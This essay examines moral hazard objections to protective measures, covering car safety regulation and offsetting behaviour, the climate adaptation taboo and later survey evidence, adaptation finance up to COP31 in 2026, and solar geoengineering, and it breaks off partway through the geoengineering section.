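# Moral hazard objections to risk mitigation in climate, drugs and civil defense, and what they show about AI safety

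## What the moral hazard objection says

A moral hazard objection is an argument against limiting the damage from a hazard, on the ground that doing so makes people more willing to accept the hazard or add to it. In climate policy, critics warned that planning for higher seas, and later research on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, would weaken the will to cut greenhouse gas emissions. In drug policy, critics argued that clean syringes and overdose antidotes would make drug use safer and so more common. During the Cold War, opponents of fallout shelters feared that people who expected to survive a nuclear war would do less to avoid one. Critics now raise a similar objection to AI safety research that assumes developers will be careless and regulation will be weak.

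Each dispute sets *prevention* against *protective work*. Prevention stops or shrinks a hazard at its source, for example by cutting emissions, reducing drug use, avoiding war or slowing reckless AI development. Protective work, such as sea walls, clean syringes, shelters and cheap safety measures at a careless AI developer, reduces the harm done if the hazard persists. Whether a measure counts as preventive or protective depends on the hazard in question. A clean syringe prevents HIV infection, but it is protective with respect to drug use because the person still injects. A critic can accept that the sea wall holds and the syringe is clean, and still object to how people will respond to them.

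"Mitigation" is an ambiguous word for protective work. *Mitigation* (2017), from the United Nations disaster office (UNDRR), defines it as lessening the adverse impacts of a hazardous event, but notes that climate policy uses it for reducing greenhouse gas emissions. "Mitigation comes first" could therefore be a plea for protective work or for prevention, depending on whether a flood engineer or a climate negotiator says it. Calling the climate sense "emissions cuts" avoids the confusion.

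### From fire insurance to car safety

The phrase "moral hazard" comes from nineteenth-century fire insurance. According to Baker's *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (1996), insurers used it to mean a mix of bad character and temptation. They refused to insure people of bad character, and they wrote contracts that gave decent people little to gain from a fire. Many people already believed that insurance encouraged wrongdoing, but the insurers' claim that they could control it was new.

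Kenneth Arrow's *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* brought the idea of moral hazard into economics in 1963. Arrow wrote that the insured event should ideally be outside the individual's control. In practice, carelessness affects the chance of a fire, and a medical bill depends on the choice of doctor and how willing the patient is to use medical care. Many insurers had responded with coinsurance, which requires the patient to pay part of each bill. Arrow still called the case for insurance "overwhelming".

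Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that a patient who seeks more care once insured shows a response "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior". Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a short history of the exchange, reprints the passage. Everyone who buys the policy shares the cost of the extra care, so no single patient has a reason to hold back. Pauly concluded that some medical expenses should go uninsured even if everybody dislikes risk, and Arrow conceded that complete insurance stops being optimal once it changes how much care people demand. They were arguing about how much cover to sell and who should pay which part of the bill, and neither wanted to abolish insurance. Refusing to hand out syringes is a more extreme position because it withholds the protection entirely.

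In popular use, the idea became a rule that Baker sums up, in a newspaper columnist's words, as "less is more." Under this rule, less welfare means less poverty, and less compensation for injured workers means safer workplaces. Baker objected that the economists' model rests on assumptions that often fail: that money fully compensates for the loss, that individuals control whether the loss happens, and that institutions do nothing to reduce the incentive to be careless. The assumption about compensation fits protective work badly. Someone whom an antidote revives from an overdose is still worse off than if the overdose had never happened, so a good part of the reason to avoid one remains.

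Economists also distinguish two kinds of moral hazard. *The morals of moral hazard* uses *ex ante* moral hazard for a person's influence on the likelihood of a loss, and *ex post* moral hazard for behavior after the loss, such as choosing a more expensive treatment than necessary. Baker found that insurance affects how people recover from losses more than how they prevent them. Critics' argument against protective work depends on the ex ante effect, which is the smaller of the two.

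Sam Peltzman applied the argument about insurance to physical safety. In the mid to late 1960s the US government required new cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would be about 20 percent higher without these devices. Peltzman's 1975 article, "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation", compared actual deaths with an estimate of what they would have been without the rules, and he found that the rules had not reduced the total. Deaths of vehicle occupants fell, but deaths of pedestrians and motorcyclists rose, according to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), a chapter on Peltzman and his UCLA colleagues. Peltzman tentatively suggested that drivers drove more "intensely" because they were less likely to die in a crash. Other researchers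 had stated the hypothesis five years earlier, but his test made it famous, and economists began to call it the Peltzman effect.

Later studies have supported Peltzman's mechanism more than his estimate of its size. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting in the national data, but the engineering benefits of the devices appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model on richer data and found little or no offset. Laws that require people to wear seat belts offer a cleaner test, because American states adopted them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used that variation and found that belts reduce traffic deaths, though by less than the official estimate, with no significant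 sign of riskier driving. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019 and found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer occupant deaths. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, which should rise if belts make drivers more reckless, mostly did not change, although a few versions of the analysis, such as some that give populous states more weight, showed an increase.

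Other studies find larger offsets. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) concluded that riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes. Racing drivers have a strong incentive to convert safety into speed, and they may offset completely. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged.

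The argument continues. According to Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, crash tests and studies of police accident reports find that seat belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60 percent, while studies of whole states find a reduction of about 10 percent. They attribute the gap partly to research that looks only at crashes and so misses any change in how people drive beforehand, and partly to selection, since careful drivers are more likely to wear seat belts. The gap therefore doesn't measure risk compensation alone. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his 1975 paper "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo, and says he never told anyone not to wear a seat belt. He says his critics accept that some offset occurs but dispute its size.

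### Five ways for protective work to backfire

Peltzman's drivers illustrate *risk compensation*, in which people do more of a risky activity, or do it less carefully, once it becomes safer, as when a driver with antilock brakes follows the car ahead more closely. Critics also have in mind *political substitution*, in which voters, officials and funders support prevention less because protective work exists. For example, a town that has just paid for a sea wall may vote against a carbon tax.

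In *normalization*, protective work weakens the social norm against a hazard by signaling that the hazard is acceptable or inevitable. A teenager who passes an official syringe exchange on the way to school may conclude that city officials now accept heroin use. In *use as cover*, someone who profits from the hazard cites protective work as a reason to be left alone. An oil company, for example, might bring up sunlight reflection whenever legislators propose limits on drilling. In *adversary response*, a rival interprets protective work as preparation for conflict and acts more dangerously. A government that sees its enemy digging shelters may suspect a planned first strike and put its own missiles on higher alert.

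Each of these calls for different evidence, so it matters which one a critic means. Traffic deaths are evidence only about risk compensation. A survey of voters can test political substitution, but it can't show how an oil company's lobbyists will use the same news. Baker's point about control also helps to distinguish them. Drivers set their own speed, so risk compensation is at least possible on the road. A family behind a sea wall has almost no influence on the world's emissions, however safe it feels, so a critic of sea walls has to rely on arguments about politics, norms or lobbyists.

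Protective work can also raise support for prevention by making the hazard vivid, as when a town's plan for a sea wall shows residents a map of their own streets under water. This effect is called *risk salience*. Wagner and Zizzamia call it "inverse moral hazards" in *Green Moral Hazards*, and they advise opponents of solar geoengineering to exploit it by using the subject to draw attention to climate change. Seat belts may have a similar effect. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter by the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, reviews field and test-track studies of drivers whom the law or an experimenter required to wear belts. Evans thought the evidence weakly suggested that belts made drivers slightly more cautious, perhaps because fastening one reminds a driver that crashes happen. So we need evidence to determine even the direction of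 people's response to protective work.

Moral hazard requires somebody to respond to the protection itself. The common complaint that protective work takes money and staff away from prevention is therefore a separate objection, about budgets. It may be true, and even decisive, but it would apply even if no driver, voter or rival ever heard of the protective work. A new source of money would resolve the budget conflict without reducing moral hazard.

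### How much extra risk cancels the benefit

Total harm is the amount of risky activity multiplied by the harm per unit of activity. The activity might be miles driven, injections or tonnes of carbon dioxide; for civil defense it is the chance of a war, and the harm per unit is the number of people a war would kill. Call the activity *A* and the harm per unit *h*. If protective work cuts *h* by a fraction *r*, and people respond by raising *A* by a fraction *g*, then

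new harm = *A*(1 + *g*) × *h*(1 − *r*).

This equals the old harm when (1 + *g*)(1 − *r*) = 1, which gives

*g* = *r* / (1 − *r*).

If protection removes 40 percent of the harm per unit of activity, and activity then rises by 20 percent, total harm is 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 of its old level, a fall of 28 percent. Activity would have to rise by 0.4 / 0.6, or 67 percent, to cancel the gain. The required rise grows steeply as protection improves. Activity must double if protection halves the harm per unit, and grow tenfold if it removes nine-tenths.

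Evans described the same effect by writing the actual change in safety as (1 + *f*) times the change that engineers would expect if nobody altered their behavior. In the example above, engineers expect a 40 percent gain and the actual gain is 28 percent, so *f* is −0.3, which means that changes in behavior cancel three-tenths of the expected gain. A value of *f* between 0 and −1 is a *partial offset*. A value of −1 is a *full offset*, and the protective work achieves nothing. Only a value below −1, where the protective work does net harm, should be called *backfire*.

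Road safety studies have found offsets of very different sizes. Swedish drivers with studded tires took a curve faster than drivers without them but kept a larger margin against skidding, which is a partial offset. In Munich, researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without antilock brakes, and the total number of crashes was the same. Measured by crashes, that is a full offset, but the crashes the brakes seemed to induce were milder than those they prevented, so harm probably still fell. Painted crosswalks are Evans's clearest example of backfire. Over five years, cars hit 177 pedestrians in 400 painted crosswalks and 31 in 400 unpainted ones. The painted ones had more foot traffic, but they were still about twice as dangerous per pedestrian. Backfire is most likely when protection feels much stronger than it is, and paint does nothing to soften a collision. If approaching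 drivers take no extra care, *r* in the formula is close to zero, and almost any loss of caution among pedestrians is enough to make crossing more dangerous.

Critics often prove that riskier behavior offsets part of a safety measure's benefit, then assert that the measure backfires. The Fraser Institute quotes a study of the American stock-car series NASCAR in which a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious driver injuries while accidents per race increased. The increase is good evidence of risk compensation, but no evidence that the restraint was a mistake. The widest gap in the seat-belt dispute is between crash tests, which suggest that belts cut the risk of death by 45 percent, and statewide data, which suggest about 10 percent. Even if changes in driving explained all of that gap, *f* would be about −0.78, and belts would still save lives. In 1949 the British statistician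 R. J. Smeed argued that drivers would nearly always take back some of the benefit of better roads, but he saw no reason why they should always take back exactly all of it.

The simple formula leaves out who bears the harm, which matters for Peltzman's pedestrians. A seat belt doesn't protect them, so their *r* is zero and any increase in risky driving only adds to their harm. Suppose belts cut the harm per mile to occupants by 40 percent and risky driving rises by 20 percent. Occupants' harm falls by 28 percent and pedestrians' harm rises by 20 percent. Total harm then rises if occupants bore less than about 42 percent of the initial harm. A critic who can show that the danger falls mainly on people the measure doesn't protect needs a much smaller change in behavior to make the case.

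## The taboo on adapting to climate change

Adapting to climate change means reducing the harm from a warmer climate, for example by building sea walls, planting drought-resistant crops or warning people before a heatwave. From the early 1990s until about 2007, many campaigners for emissions cuts distrusted adaptation, and some publicly opposed it.

Before adaptation became taboo, people in the policy discussions of the 1980s considered it an important option, according to *Lifting the taboo on adaptation* (Pielke, Prins and colleagues, 2007), a commentary in *Nature*. In 1980 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences about the idea that adapting might be easier or cheaper than cutting emissions, and an Academy committee took up the question in its 1983 report, *Changing Climate* (Oreskes, Stainforth and Smith, *Adaptation to Global Warming*, 2010).

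By 1992 the mood had changed. Al Gore, then a US senator and soon to be vice president, called adaptation a "kind of laziness" and an arrogant faith that people could react in time to save themselves. The charge of laziness is about political substitution, where people who expect to cope with a warmer world don't bother to prevent one. The charge of arrogance is that adaptation will work less well than its supporters think. The two charges are stronger together, for the same reason that painted crosswalks were so dangerous. If voters relax because of protection that turns out to be weak, even a small loss of effort on emissions leaves them worse off.

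In 1998, Michael Thompson and Steve Rayner compared environmentalists' attitude to adaptation with the religious right's distaste for sex education, which it sees as an ethical compromise that encourages teenagers to experiment. The comparison fits the tone of the dispute better than its logic. A lesson on contraception might directly change what a teenager does, but adaptation could discourage emissions cuts only through politics, and for a long time nobody tested whether it did.

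### A treaty that counted adaptation as a cost

When governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, they acknowledged that some adaptation would be necessary. But the convention's definition of climate change made adaptation look like a bad investment and made it hard to fund. Roger Pielke Jr., a policy researcher at the University of Colorado who co-wrote the *Nature* commentary, described the problem in *Misdefining "climate change"* (2005).

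The convention defines climate change as change that people cause, directly or indirectly, by altering the composition of the atmosphere, over and above natural variability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, uses a wider definition that includes any change in climate over time, natural or human. Pielke used a thought experiment to show his students why the difference matters. In one world, fossil fuels warm the planet. In another, the sun grows slightly brighter and the climate changes in exactly the same way. People on the coast need the same wind-resistant houses in both worlds, but under the convention's definition only the first world has any climate change to adapt to.

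The convention's definition makes adaptation look less worthwhile than it is. Suppose a sea wall costs $100 million. Over its life it prevents $150 million of damage from storms that would have come anyway, and $50 million of damage added by warming. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts all $200 million of benefits and favors the wall. The convention's definition excludes the $150 million, because ordinary storms aren't climate change, so the wall appears to cost more than it saves. Pielke found an even cruder distortion in a 1996 IPCC report, which discussed both the costs and benefits of cutting emissions but only the costs of adaptation.

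A similar rule determined who paid. The Global Environment Facility, which financed projects under the convention, would cover only the share of a flood project's cost that matched the extra harm from climate change. In the example, warming accounts for a quarter of the damage, so the Facility would pay $25 million. The government would have to work out how much of its future flooding to blame on greenhouse gases, then find the other $75 million elsewhere. Observers at the 2004 climate conference in Buenos Aires reported that these calculations, and the search for other funders, made the money almost impossible for the poorest countries to get.

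There is a case for the rule, since countries that caused the warming arguably owe compensation for it but not for every storm, and other international agencies already worked on disasters and development. Pielke left open why negotiators had chosen the definition. The definition would have kept adaptation short of money even if nobody had worried that sea walls make people complacent, so moral hazard arguments can't explain the whole shortage.

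Pielke also argued that emissions cuts would do little to reduce some of the harms that campaigners cited to justify them. In one set of projections for tropical cyclone losses in 2050, changes in population and wealth had 22 to 60 times as much effect as changes in the storms. For malaria, he cited an estimate that 8.8 billion people would be at risk by the 2080s without climate change, and that unchecked warming would add at most 323 million, about 3.5 percent of the total. David King, the British government's chief scientific adviser, replied that there was no real choice between acting on climate change and acting on poverty and disease.

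These numbers are strong evidence for bed nets and building codes. They are weaker evidence against emissions cuts, because cyclones and malaria are only two of the harms of climate change, and each tonne of carbon dioxide adds to all of them.

### Lifting the taboo

The *Nature* commentary of February 2007 gave three reasons why the taboo could not last. Emissions cuts take decades to have a discernible effect on the climate, so people will live through further warming whatever governments decide. Vulnerability is also rising for reasons unrelated to greenhouse gases, such as rapid population growth on coasts and in places short of water. And in the Delhi Declaration of 2002, developing countries, whose people would suffer most, called for the climate talks to pay more attention to adaptation.

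Pielke and colleagues used the Philippines to illustrate the point about vulnerability. Policymakers there had begun to worry about a sea-level rise of 1 to 3 millimeters a year, while groundwater pumping was causing the land to sink by several centimeters a year, and in places by more than ten. A government that saw flooding only as a climate problem would miss most of the cause. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, commentators likewise argued over whether global warming had affected the storm, although scientists had known for decades that such a disaster was coming.

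Daniel Sarewitz, another of the authors, said in a 2007 university press release, *Adaptation to global climate change is an essential response*, that people had portrayed adaptation as "a sort of selling out" because it accepts that the future will differ from the present. He added that the future would differ anyway, so refusing to adapt would condemn millions to death and disruption.

The commentary showed that refusing to adapt does serious harm, and that emissions cuts can't make up for it within the lifetime of many of the people harmed. Gore could still have been right about political substitution, because adaptation could be urgent and still weaken support for emissions cuts. In 1992 a critic could imagine giving up some adaptation in exchange for faster prevention. By 2007 global emissions were still rising, and that trade looked much worse.

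Gore changed his mind the following year. "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention," he told *The Economist*, as quoted in Pielke's *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* (2008). He explained that poor countries are vulnerable and need help. That is a reason to accept the risk that adaptation would replace prevention, but it doesn't show that the risk was small. Pielke welcomed the reversal but warned that adaptation would remain an afterthought as long as governments treated the money for it as a cost of failing to cut emissions.

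In the comments under the same post, Pielke accepted a moral hazard argument. When a reader asked how high New Orleans should build its defenses, he replied that there was good reason not to make them as strong as possible, since that would encourage more development in a vulnerable place. This is plausible because families and developers choose where to build, and a stronger levee can lead them to put more houses in the path of the next flood that overtops it. Zoning rules and insurance prices that reflect the danger would address this kind of risk compensation, which is not evidence about whether the levee increases carbon dioxide emissions.

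### Adaptation as an argument against emissions cuts

Those who distrusted adaptation had seen others use it as an argument against emissions cuts. The Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg claimed in 2001 that radical emissions cuts would cost far more than adapting to higher temperatures. Nigel Lawson, a former British chancellor of the exchequer, called adaptation "far and away the most cost effective approach" in 2006. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, promoted the same view. In 2008 the *Los Angeles Times* summed up the position of adaptation's advocates as "Just deal with it".

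Oreskes and colleagues, who collected these examples, objected that nobody could say which policy was cheaper, because nobody could price adaptation without knowing what people would have to adapt to. Climate models of the time divided the world into cells 100 to 500 kilometers across, too large to guide decisions about a town's sea wall or a farm's crops. Over much of the American Midwest, the models gave conflicting projections of whether summers would become wetter or drier, so a farmer relying on them would have to prepare for both. The models also couldn't realistically simulate extreme outcomes such as the rapid collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

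They read the 1983 Academy report this way. The idea that adaptation might be cheaper was already familiar, but the committee, led by the physicist William Nierenberg, recognized that it couldn't tell. The economists William Nordhaus and Gary Yohe wrote in the report that "we do not now know" whether the side effects of warming would be more costly than strict limits on emissions. Lomborg and Lawson later made the argument without this doubt. Still, even the careful version was of some use to a government that would rather not regulate, because such a government can treat an open question as permission to wait.

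Pielke complained that the *Los Angeles Times* had misrepresented him by reporting that he thought adapting to warming was cheaper and more effective than fighting it. Strong support for adaptation, he wrote, doesn't rule out strong support for emissions cuts. Oreskes and colleagues agreed that the two are compatible in principle, but answered that attention and money are limited, and that readers will easily take a plea for more adaptation as a plea for fewer cuts, as the reporter had. A harsher post on the environmental site Grist, *The adaptation trap and the nonskeptical delayers like Roger Pielke*, proposed asking anyone who promotes adaptation what concentration of carbon dioxide they would aim for and how they would get there. It called those who wouldn't answer "delayers". The tone is unpleasant, but the question is sensible because it helps distinguish people who want both policies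 from those who want neither.

The practice has continued. *Republicans in the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation* (Bayes, Molden and Druckman, 2025) cites an analysis of blog posts from climate-skeptic think tanks in the United States and Germany. The think tanks repeatedly argued for putting adaptation first, saying that this avoids economic harm and that warming may even help farmers. The paper also notes that the Republican governors of Florida and Texas have funded large resilience projects without directly acknowledging a need to address climate change.

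The record shows that adaptation was used as cover for opposing emissions cuts. But Lomborg and Lawson relied on a claim about what adaptation would cost, which they could make whether or not anybody built a sea wall, so refusing to plan for higher seas didn't deprive them of the argument. It may even have helped them, since a city that hasn't drawn up detailed plans doesn't know what its defenses will cost and can go on believing they'll be cheap. Oreskes and colleagues themselves concluded that governments must both cut emissions and prepare to adapt.

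### What people do when they hear about adaptation

Researchers began to test political substitution experimentally in the 2010s. Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014) asked one group of survey participants, but not a second, about ways to adapt to sea-level rise in their own area. The first group was significantly more willing to reduce their own emissions, for example by flying less. The researchers attributed this to risk salience, meaning that thinking about local defenses made the threat feel close and imminent.

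Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, ran two experiments. In one, participants read one of three versions of a news article about an irrigation technology, which presented it as a way to use water more efficiently, to reduce emissions or to protect farms from drought. Political moderates who read the drought version rated climate change as a higher priority than moderates who read either of the others, and they were more willing to subsidize the technology. The other experiment, about air conditioning in municipal buildings, did not reproduce the result. Because the effect appeared in only one political group and did not replicate, it is weak evidence that learning about adaptation makes the risks of climate change more salient. Neither experiment gave any sign that hearing about adaptation reduced support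 for emissions cuts.

In the summer of 2014, researchers in Britain tried a broader design with 800 people from an online panel, matched to the population by age, gender, region and social background. Everyone read the same short warning about storms, heatwaves and floods. Each person then read one of four texts, which described what either individuals or the government could do, either to adapt or to cut emissions. On average, the text people read made no difference to any of six measures. These included support for emissions policies and a scale designed to detect moral hazard directly, by asking whether people would worry less about emissions if the government adapted.

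The averages hid a modest difference between people who started out unconcerned about climate change and those who were highly concerned. Unconcerned people who read about adaptation were more likely to believe that climate change was real, and more willing to support emissions policies, than those who read about emissions cuts. Highly concerned people tended to respond better to the text about emissions cuts. The most likely explanation is that skeptics dislike regulation and find a problem easier to believe in when the proposed remedy doesn't threaten them. Because every participant read about one remedy or the other, the experiment doesn't show how either text compares with reading neither.

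*Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship* (Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash, 2018) came closest to testing a real policy. In the study, 2,000 Americans read an invented newspaper article about a proposed gasoline tax. The control group read that failure to cut emissions could end in catastrophe, and the other groups read about the possible costs of adapting. The cost information slightly raised support for the tax, and more specific figures raised it further. This is encouraging, but it doesn't quite address Gore's fear that people would see adaptation as a comfortable way out, because an article about the costs of adapting gives the opposite impression. The result is more relevant to Lomborg's argument, because it suggests that detailed information about those costs gives people a reason to cut emissions.

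Two other studies often come up in this debate, but neither tests moral hazard. One, *Hand in Hand* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2015), surveyed 616 people in Britain and 309 in Switzerland. Those who supported adaptation policies also tended to support emissions policies, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.61. People evidently don't see the two as rivals, but both kinds of support could come from a common cause, such as believing that climate change is dangerous. A person could also favor both policies while supporting emissions cuts slightly less than if nobody had mentioned adaptation. The survey also complicates the usual account of risk salience, because support for both kinds of policy was linked more to a belief that climate change threatened distant places than to a belief that it threatened the respondent's own area. Perceived local risk was the best predictor only of people's plans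 to protect themselves.

Bayes and colleagues surveyed 1,516 Republicans in December 2024 about adapting to extreme weather. For half of them, the questions included a phrase attributing the weather to human-induced climate change. Leaving the phrase out raised average support for adaptation policies from 4.23 to 4.59 on a seven-point scale. Support for emissions policies, which everyone rated afterward, was 4.18 in one group and 4.17 in the other. So a politician can gain Republican support for flood defenses by not mentioning climate change, apparently without an immediate loss of support for emissions cuts. Both groups had just answered questions about adaptation, so the study can't show whether discussing adaptation changes support for emissions cuts. The researchers also worry that talking about extreme weather without mentioning its cause could undermine emissions cuts over time.

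None of these experiments found that adaptation messages lowered average support for emissions cuts. Gore's prediction was plausible in 1992, but tests on the public have not supported it.

The experiments measure what people say a few minutes after reading a page of text. They don't measure how governments behave, such as how a finance ministry spends a fixed aid budget, what a lobbyist tells a committee, or how a negotiator trades one promise for another. Voters might also react differently to ten years of visible flood defenses than to one article about them. A direct test would compare governments' emissions policies before and after they invested heavily in adaptation, but wealth, party politics and recent floods would affect both the investment and the policies. The results would therefore be hard to interpret. For example, the governors of Florida and Texas may be using resilience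 projects as a substitute for emissions cuts, or they may have opposed the cuts anyway, in which case the projects at least provide some protection.

If adaptation prevented 20 percent of the damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide, emissions would have to rise 25 percent above what they would otherwise have been to cancel the gain. Damage probably grows faster than emissions, so the true threshold is lower. Reaching it would still take a substantial political reaction, and the surveys show no sign of even a small one.

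The moral hazard argument also depends on whom the adaptation protects. A Dutch sea wall protects voters who have some say over Dutch emissions, but an embankment in Bangladesh protects people who emit little, and it gives a motorist in Ohio no new reason to feel safe. When rich countries pay for the embankment, they should, if anything, have more reason to cut emissions, since lower emissions mean smaller bills later. Pielke and colleagues describe this logic in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, under which rich countries could in principle avoid adaptation costs by cutting more. In practice their contributions were voluntary, which removed most of that incentive. A rich government might still use its payments to ease its conscience or deflect criticism. But the ordinary moral hazard argument, in which protected people grow careless, is weakest for adaptation in poor countries,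 where money is shortest.

### What the taboo cost

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published the latest figures on November 4 in its *Adaptation Gap Report 2026*. Developing countries will need roughly $305 billion a year by 2035 to adapt, according to the UN news report carried in Global Issues' *'The world is not ready'* (2026). allAfrica's *UNEP Warns Developing Countries Face Widening Climate Adaptation Funding Crisis* (2026) reports that developed countries sent them between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in public money for adaptation in 2024, only about $1 billion more than the year before. That is about a tenth of the estimated need, and tripling the money would cover 29 percent at most.

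Adaptation has also received less money than emissions cuts, according to Carbon Brief's *Five charts which explain the gap in finance for climate adaptation*, on UNEP's 2025 report. The Paris Agreement of 2015 had promised a balance between the two. In Glasgow in 2021, developed countries pledged to double their adaptation finance from its 2019 level to about $40 billion a year by 2025, but UNEP warned that they were on course to miss that target.

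The taboo does not explain the whole gap of about $275 billion a year. The figure compares money sent in 2024 with a need projected for 2035, and it leaves out what developing countries spend from their own budgets. Rich countries also had other reasons to hold back. Donors benefit from emissions cuts anywhere, while a sea wall in Mozambique benefits Mozambique, and the convention's narrow definition made adaptation projects hard to approve. Gore gave up his objection in 2008, but the money sent in 2024 still covered only about a tenth of the need. If the taboo had been the main obstacle, funding should have risen much faster once it was gone.

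If environmentalists had backed adaptation from the start, rich countries might now provide twice the roughly $30 billion a year they give for it. That assumption is generous to the taboo's critics, and even then four-fifths of the need would still be unmet. The extra $30 billion is an order-of-magnitude guess, and the true figure could well be lower. But that much money would pay for a lot of drainage, storm shelters and warning systems in places that already flood.

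Annual flows may also understate what was lost early on. Sea walls and water systems take decades to plan and build, and cities kept growing on low coasts between 1992 and 2007. Pielke and colleagues described a regime that had put fifteen years of money and diplomatic effort into emissions while playing down adaptation. Some of that effort was surely worthwhile, but judging by the experiments, the part that went into keeping adaptation off the agenda achieved very little, because the public reaction it was meant to prevent doesn't seem to occur.

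### Antalya, November 2026

Countries disagreed about both adaptation money and fossil fuels at COP31, the 2026 UN climate conference, which Turkey hosted in Antalya and led jointly with Australia. The talks ended on Sunday, November 22, two days late, which The Local's *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026) called record overtime. Countries failed to agree on the main political decision, the "Antalya pact". The draft lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), and the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours. Countries also did not settle a proposed target of $120 billion for adaptation, about four times what developed countries sent in 2024.

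The EU presented its refusal as a defense of science. All 27 member states declined to endorse a text that neither reflected climate science nor acknowledged the role of fossil fuels, according to The Brussels Times' *EU rejects COP31 decision, citing failure to address science and fossil fuels* (2026). They believed accepting it would put the Paris Agreement at risk. Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, called the text "a step backwards on science and ambition".

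Many developing countries blamed the EU. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) describe the dispute in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for Third World Network, an advocacy group sympathetic to those countries. In their account, the EU threatened to walk out unless the pact mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. Many developing countries were willing to adopt the draft though it was weak on finance, including on the promise to triple adaptation money, and they thought it already favored the EU's priorities on emissions. One negotiator said the demand smacked of hypocrisy, since the EU had turned to African countries for gas.

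The two sides also disagree about who was in the majority. Chatterjee and Kung write that the EU claimed that 130 countries supported a fossil fuel roadmap, but they count more than 100 developing countries that did not. The convention has 198 parties, so the two numbers can't both be right. The European Parliament's researchers support the EU's account in *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), where they report that a small group blocked any language on fossil fuels and that a majority refused a text without it.

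The pact's collapse hurt adaptation somewhat, though how much is hard to say. The same researchers list adaptation for vulnerable countries and early warning systems among the points that were lost when the pact collapsed. Chatterjee and Kung report that countries still adopted separate decisions on the global goal for adaptation, national adaptation plans and the Adaptation Fund, though they call the results weak. The $120 billion target might have failed anyway, since the draft that the EU rejected was vague about money.

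The EU's position in Antalya differed greatly from Gore's in 1992. The EU said it objected to the missing language on fossil fuels, and it did not oppose in principle paying for sea walls. Adaptation suffered because it was part of a package that needed everyone's consent, and some governments would not consent without a commitment to prevention. The split was not simply between rich and poor countries, since some of the countries most exposed to climate change also rejected the pact. They presumably judged that no amount of adaptation on offer would protect them if fossil fuel use continued.

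## Solar geoengineering and support for cutting emissions

Solar geoengineering means reflecting a small share of sunlight back into space to cool the planet, without removing the greenhouse gases that warm it. In the version scientists study most, aircraft would release sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would form a thin, bright haze. Large volcanic eruptions also create this kind of haze. Scientists believe Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption cooled the planet by about 0.5°C over the next two years, according to Environmental News Network's *How Cooling the Planet with Geoengineering Would Upend Climate Economics* (2026). Lazard (2026) writes in *Planetary Power* that temperatures could start to fall within months of deployment. Rainfall would also change, but climate models disagree about how much and in which direction.

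Moral hazard is a more serious worry for solar geoengineering than for sea walls, which each protect only one stretch of coast. A haze over the whole planet would also protect the people who emit the most and have the most say over emissions policy.

The haze also looks cheap. *Geoengineering the Climate* (Keith, 2000) put the cost of stratospheric sulfur at around a dollar or less for each ton of carbon it offsets, compared with $100 to $500 a ton for cutting emissions by more than about half. The last tons of emissions are the hardest to eliminate, but each added unit of haze costs no more than the first. A finance minister could therefore imagine the haze replacing emissions cuts entirely, while nobody could imagine sea walls doing so. Keith also warned that one or a few countries could act alone. That danger may be smaller than it sounds. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?*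 (Salata Institute, 2026) reports a Harvard researcher's conclusion that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature.

Finally, the haze would reduce warming without removing carbon dioxide, which would keep building up and acidifying the oceans. The particles fall out within a year or two, so somebody would have to keep replacing them, and an abrupt stop would cause a sharp rebound in warming. This makes a partial offset from higher emissions more dangerous than one from riskier driving. Suppose the haze halved the harm from each ton of carbon dioxide, and emissions then rose by 30 percent. Total harm would be 35 percent lower for as long as the flights continued. If a war or an economic collapse grounded the aircraft, the protection would end, but much of the extra carbon dioxide would remain for centuries.

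### Keith's term and its critics

Keith borrowed the phrase "moral hazard" from insurance. He asked whether "mere knowledge" of a geoengineering method that was clearly cheap and safe would weaken the political will to cut emissions. To illustrate the danger, he imagined a treaty in which countries agree to keep carbon dioxide below 600 parts per million and then bring it under 450 by a fixed date. Cutting emissions proves more expensive than they expected, and the climate proves more sensitive. The coalition behind the treaty is just strong enough to keep the targets but too weak to tighten them. Somebody then proposes a temporary sunshade in space to limit the damage while concentrations peak. The sunshade may be the best policy available and still encourage governments to retreat from the treaty.

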